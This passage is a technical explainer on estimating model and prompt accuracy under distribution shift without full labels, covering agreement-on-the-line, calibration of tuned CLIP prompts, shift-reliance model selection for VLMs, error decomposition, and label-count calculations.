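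No method can avoid such failures in general. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if they also determine the new relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x). In an invented example, half the patients at a hospital are ill. A shadow appears on 90% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones, and the model reports disease whenever the shadow is present, so its accuracy is 80%. At a second hospital, 42% of scans have the shadow, compared with 60% at the first.

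If the disease has become rarer but looks the same on scans (label shift), 20% of the patients are ill and accuracy has fallen to 74%. If the probability of illness given the presence or absence of the shadow is unchanged (covariate shift), accuracy has risen to about 82%. The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone must be wrong in at least one.

### Agreement between several models

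Another method compares the answers of several models. If many models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on development data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the same is often true of agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer. For neural networks, the two lines nearly coincide. Since agreement can be measured without labels, its line can be used to estimate the models' accuracy on the new data.

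The procedure needs at least three models:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled development data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the development data and on the new data.
3. Fit a line to the agreements, after applying the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, to straighten the relationship:

   Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a Φ⁻¹(agreement on development data) + b

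4. If the points lie close to the line, use the same a and b for accuracy:

   Φ⁻¹(A_T) = a Φ⁻¹(A_D) + b

Baek and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set. A model with 80% accuracy on the original test set has Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.842. The line gives 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, so the estimated accuracy is Φ(0.544) = 70.7%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%, so the estimate is 2 points too high.

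This version is called ALine-S. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. For models i and j, it sets

½[Φ⁻¹(A_T,i) + Φ⁻¹(A_T,j)] = Φ⁻¹(G_T) + a(½[Φ⁻¹(A_D,i) + Φ⁻¹(A_D,j)] − Φ⁻¹(G_D))

where G_D and G_T are the pair's agreement on development and new data. Every pair gives one such equation, and least squares finds the accuracies that fit them best. The table shows average errors in percentage points. R² measures how closely the agreements follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit.

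| New data | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The advantage over ATC is that scattered agreements are a sign, visible without labels, that the estimate is unreliable. The agreements were scattered on the tissue slides and the wildlife photographs, and ATC was off by about 12 points on each with no such sign.

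The method depends on the models making different mistakes, which models that share most of their weights may not do. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed this with linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings. The probes in each group differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or the subset of the data used for training. The agreement line matched the accuracy line only when the starting weights differed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with different starting weights, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets. In the last two cases, the probes kept agreeing on the new images even when they were wrong, which makes an estimate too high.

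The method still needed a good fit between the agreements. On ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, where R² was 0.89, ALine-S's estimates were off by 47% of the true accuracy and ATC's by 13%. Saxena and colleagues also found the method unreliable for different pretraining checkpoints of a language model used without fine-tuning.

They did not test groups of prompts. A search that keeps its 20 best prompts provides 190 pairs, which is plenty for fitting a line. But prompts for the same model can agree on the wrong answer, for example when a new scanner blurs the lesions, and the method would then overestimate the accuracy of all of them. Anyone using the method this way should first test it on an earlier shift with labels.

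### Why a tuned prompt can mislead a confidence-based estimate

ATC assumes that a given level of confidence means much the same on old and new data. Prompt tuning can break this assumption when the classes change. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, measured the calibration of nine prompt-tuning methods in the base-to-new test on ten datasets. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

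ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. These are the results for CLIP, in percent:

| Prompt | Base accuracy | Base ECE | New accuracy | New ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.2 | 3.8 | 74.9 | 4.7 |
| CoOp | 81.5 | 6.8 | 69.3 | 12.6 |
| MaPLe | 82.4 | 3.3 | 75.6 | 6.2 |
| CoOp with M-PFT | 83.0 | 2.9 | 72.7 | 4.8 |

The direction of CoOp's calibration errors matters even more than their size. Its confidence is too low on base classes and too high on new ones. If all the miscalibration runs in those directions, average confidence rises from about 75% on base classes to 82% on new ones, while accuracy falls by 12 points.

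An estimate based on average confidence would therefore choose the wrong prompt. It would put CoOp at 82% on the new classes and the hand-written prompt at no more than 80%, although the hand-written prompt is 5.7 points more accurate. ATC would probably fail as well, because more of the new images would pass a threshold set on the base classes. Temperature scaling fitted on the base classes would make CoOp even more overconfident on the new classes, because it would raise CoOp's confidence to match its accuracy on the base classes.

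Ahamed and colleagues attribute the problem to the positions of the class embeddings. Training can push the base classes' embeddings close together, which they link to low confidence. It can also move new classes' embeddings away from where the hand-written prompt puts them, which they link to high confidence. To correct this, they add penalties to the training loss for the average cosine similarity between each class embedding and its nearest neighbour, and for the average squared angle between each class embedding and the one the hand-written prompt gives.

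The penalties work, but part of the explanation is doubtful. It relies on the log-odds between two classes being at most 2 sin(θ/2)/τ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings and τ is CLIP's temperature. With τ at 0.01 and an angle of only 10°, that limit is about 17, which still allows near certainty, so close embeddings alone would rarely force low confidence.

A change of image style seems less risky for confidence-based accuracy estimates than a change of classes. On ImageNet and its variants, MaPLe's calibration error was about 3%, compared with about 4% for the hand-written prompt. Before relying on such an estimate, it is worth checking whether the deployment data contain classes that were absent from the prompt search.

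### Ranking models by the cues they rely on

In generative VLMs, confidence can also be unreliable because the model infers objects from their usual context. A model that has learned to associate keyboards with monitors may report a keyboard with high confidence when there is none. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) proposes a method (SRA) that measures how easily such contextual cues mislead each model and how often the cues will be misleading in the new data. SRA then chooses the best of several models without running any of them on that data.

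The method covers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Its score is a predicted error rate:

predicted error = E_0 + Σ_j R_j d_j

E_0 is the source error, the model's error on 200 labelled questions where no cue misleads. R_j is the model's reliance on cue j, the extra error the cue causes when it points to the wrong answer. The shift d_j is the share of new questions where cue j points to the wrong answer. SRA picks the model with the lowest score.

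Mohammad and Younis edited 100 labelled photographs to measure a model's reliance on scene context and on text. To test scene context, they erased an object, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked the model whether the object was there. They then subtracted the model's error on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, which removes errors due to the editing or to a general tendency to answer yes. To test text, they pasted in a sentence denying that a visible object was present, and used a sentence confirming its presence as the control.

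To estimate the shift, a separate detector flags new questions on which a cue seems to mislead. Because the detector makes mistakes, they correct the flagged share q using its sensitivity and false-positive rate:

d = (q − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector catches 80% of misleading questions, wrongly flags 10% of the others and flags 38% overall, the estimated shift, meaning the share of questions that are misleading, is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 40%. Measuring the detector's error rates took 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the same collection as the new data, so the method still needs labels.

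The best model can change with how often cues mislead. In an invented example, model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, while model B has a source error of 10% and a reliance of 0.10. A has the lower predicted error only when cues mislead on fewer than one question in six. When they mislead on 80% of questions, the predicted errors are 37% for A and 18% for B.

Mohammad and Younis compared SRA with other selection rules on 87 test sets. The table shows regret, which is how many points higher the chosen model's error was than that of the best of 21 candidates. In the last three columns, cues mislead on 80% of the questions.

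| Selection rule | Random objects | Edited images | COCO | OpenImages | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| Source error | 1.6 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| ATC | 1.5 | 14.7 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| Average confidence | 1.9 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Agreement between models | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| Fewest false "yes" answers on POPE | 4.5 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
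| SRA | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

POPE is an older benchmark for detecting when VLMs report absent objects, and that rule picks the same model every time. ATC, average confidence and agreement all had the advantage of running every candidate on the test images, yet on OpenImages they did no better than a random choice. (The edited images resemble those used to measure reliance, which favours SRA in that column.)

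A preregistered test on new images gave similar results. On OpenImages and Objects365 combined, the chosen model's error was 18.8% with SRA and 30.4% with selection by source error. On COCO the two rules gave about the same error, 6.4% and 6.6%, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted an improvement.

These results rest on fewer distinct decisions than test sets. SRA chose a different model from source error on 29 of the 87 sets and was right to do so on 27, but those 29 choices involved only four pairs of models. In the preregistered test, SRA chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B over InternVL3-14B on every set with mostly misleading questions, as the POPE rule would have. SRA's advantage over that rule comes from other kinds of test set. Across 78 sets, its average regret was 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the POPE rule.

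The evidence that reliance itself predicts failure is more direct. Models that were misled more by pasted words also gave more false "yes" answers on real photographs with a misleading word on a physical sticker. The rank correlation was 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across nine that had not been used to design the score. Confidence predicted these errors poorly. When pasted text said that a visible object was absent, the misled models still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. In such cases, the model selected by ATC could fall more than 40 points behind the best model, while the one selected by SRA stayed within 3.

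SRA ranks models but doesn't estimate their accuracy. On the COCO sets with mostly misleading questions, its average predicted error was 37.0%, while the real error was 7.8%. All 21 models answered about 70% of COCO's misleading questions correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages, so the same share of misleading questions caused far fewer errors. The COCO detector was also weak, with a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 21%. Because these two rates are so close, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated shift by six points.

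Mohammad and Younis also tried choosing the model without SRA, by taking the one with the lowest error on a labelled sample from the test sets. On OpenImages and Objects365, with 100 labels this did worse than SRA, and with 650, the number SRA's detector had used, it did about as well. On COCO, it did better than SRA with 100 labels or more. SRA makes more sense when one calibrated detector will serve many datasets from the same source.

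### Could the same method rank prompts?

Nothing in the formula requires the candidates to be different models. For a seed and a tuned prompt on one model, it would give

predicted gain = gain on source data + Σ_j d_j (R_seed,j − R_tuned,j)

The tuned prompt loses its advantage if it makes the model rely more on a cue that is often misleading in deployment. For example, one of the skin-disease prompts in *Prompt Triage* treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign that the lesion is small. A tester could measure the effect by pasting a ruler next to large lesions and, as a control, a blank strip of the same size. Suppose the tuned prompt is 6 points more accurate than the original on source data, but the ruler lowers its accuracy by 20 points more. If the ruler is misleading in 40% of a clinic's photographs, the predicted gain there is 6 − 0.40 × 20, or −2 points.

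Mohammad and Younis ranked only models, and prompts would be harder to rank. The two models that mattered most in their tests differed in context reliance by 21 points, but two prompts for the same model may differ by much less. With 100 edited images, the typical standard error of one model's context reliance was 3.3 points. If the errors for two prompts were independent, the difference in reliance between them would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, or 3.7 after multiplying by a shift of 0.8, so a gain of 5 points would be hard to detect. Using the same edited images for both prompts would help, as would editing more images. The extra images need no new labels when the edit itself determines the correct answer.

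Reliance on a cue, measured with yes-or-no questions, did not predict how models ranked when they had to name an object in their own words (the rank correlation was −0.02). Tuned prompts often change the answer format, so a tester should measure reliance with each prompt exactly as the hospital will use it. These tests also cover only the cues the tester thinks to check, so a ruler test can't reveal that a prompt relies on a date stamp.

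### Finding the cause of a loss

If accuracy has fallen and some labels from the new data are available, the next step is to find out why. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase in error into parts due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and answers. The relation can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs common in both:

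s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of input x in development and deployment. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates on input x in the two datasets. The increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of seeing more of the familiar inputs that were already difficult;
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of a changed relation between inputs and answers;
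- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in development.

Here is an invented example with X-rays:

| Type of X-ray | Development share | Development error | Deployment share | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 60% | 10% | 0% | |
| Bedside adult | 40% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Child | 0% | | 40% | 40% |
| All | | 14% | | 31% |

Only bedside X-rays of adults occur in both datasets, so S contains only these. Of the 17-point increase, 6 points (20 − 14) come from having more bedside images, 5 (25 − 20) from a changed relation between image and label on those images, and 6 (31 − 25) from the children's X-rays.

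Real images don't fall into three types, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether an image comes from the development or the deployment data. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives input x a probability π(x) of coming from deployment, each development example gets weight π(x) and each deployment example gets weight 1 − π(x). These weights can't exceed 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can become very large. After the weights are rescaled, both samples represent S.

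With a tuned prompt, the formula should divide the gain over the seed prompt. It accepts any loss, so the error can be replaced with the difference between the two prompts' errors, and the result shows where the gain was lost. If it was lost on familiar but difficult images, the search can be repeated with more weight on them. If the relation between images and labels changed, a person should check the prompt for outdated grading rules. If the gain was lost on unfamiliar images, labelled examples of that kind are needed.

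The method can also separate the effect of different images from the effect of different questions in a VLM. Cai and colleagues let any description Z of an example replace x, so a tester could use the image embedding alone and then the image and question embeddings together. Suppose the middle term is 8 points with images alone and 2 points with both. Different questions would then explain most of what looked like a changed relation. The remaining 2 points could come from a real change in the correct answers or from a detail that the embeddings don't capture, and the calculation can't distinguish the two.

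### How many labels a comparison needs

The number of labels needed for a paired comparison follows from the standard error of the gain. If the true gain is δ and the prompts differ in correctness on a share ψ of n randomly chosen deployment examples, the standard error is

√((ψ − δ²) / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gain when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

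n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ψ − δ²) / δ²

If the prompts differ in correctness on 20% of examples and the true gain is 5 points, then

n = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 620

The table gives the number of examples for other cases.

| Prompts differ in correctness on | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of examples | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% of examples | 3,910 | 620 | 150 |
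| 30% of examples | 5,870 | 930 | 230 |

Using a separate sample for each prompt would require many more examples, about 1,090 per prompt (2,180 in all) if the accuracies were 75% and 80%. These numbers would be higher if there were several images per patient.

A hospital can plan the test before labelling anything, because the disagreement rate on unlabelled images is an upper limit for ψ. It also doesn't need to label all 620 images, because those on which both prompts give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy. On a yes-or-no task with 20% disagreement, an expert would have to label only about 124 images, preferably without seeing which prompt gave which answer. These labels are enough to measure the gain, but measuring either prompt's accuracy also requires labels for a random sample of the images on which the prompts agree.

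Even 620 examples give only a rough estimate of the retained gain. If the measured gain is 5 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 8.5. If the gain on development data was exactly 6 points, the retained gain could be from 0.25 to 1.4. The hospital would have good evidence that the tuned prompt is still better than the seed, but it couldn't tell whether most of the original gain remained.
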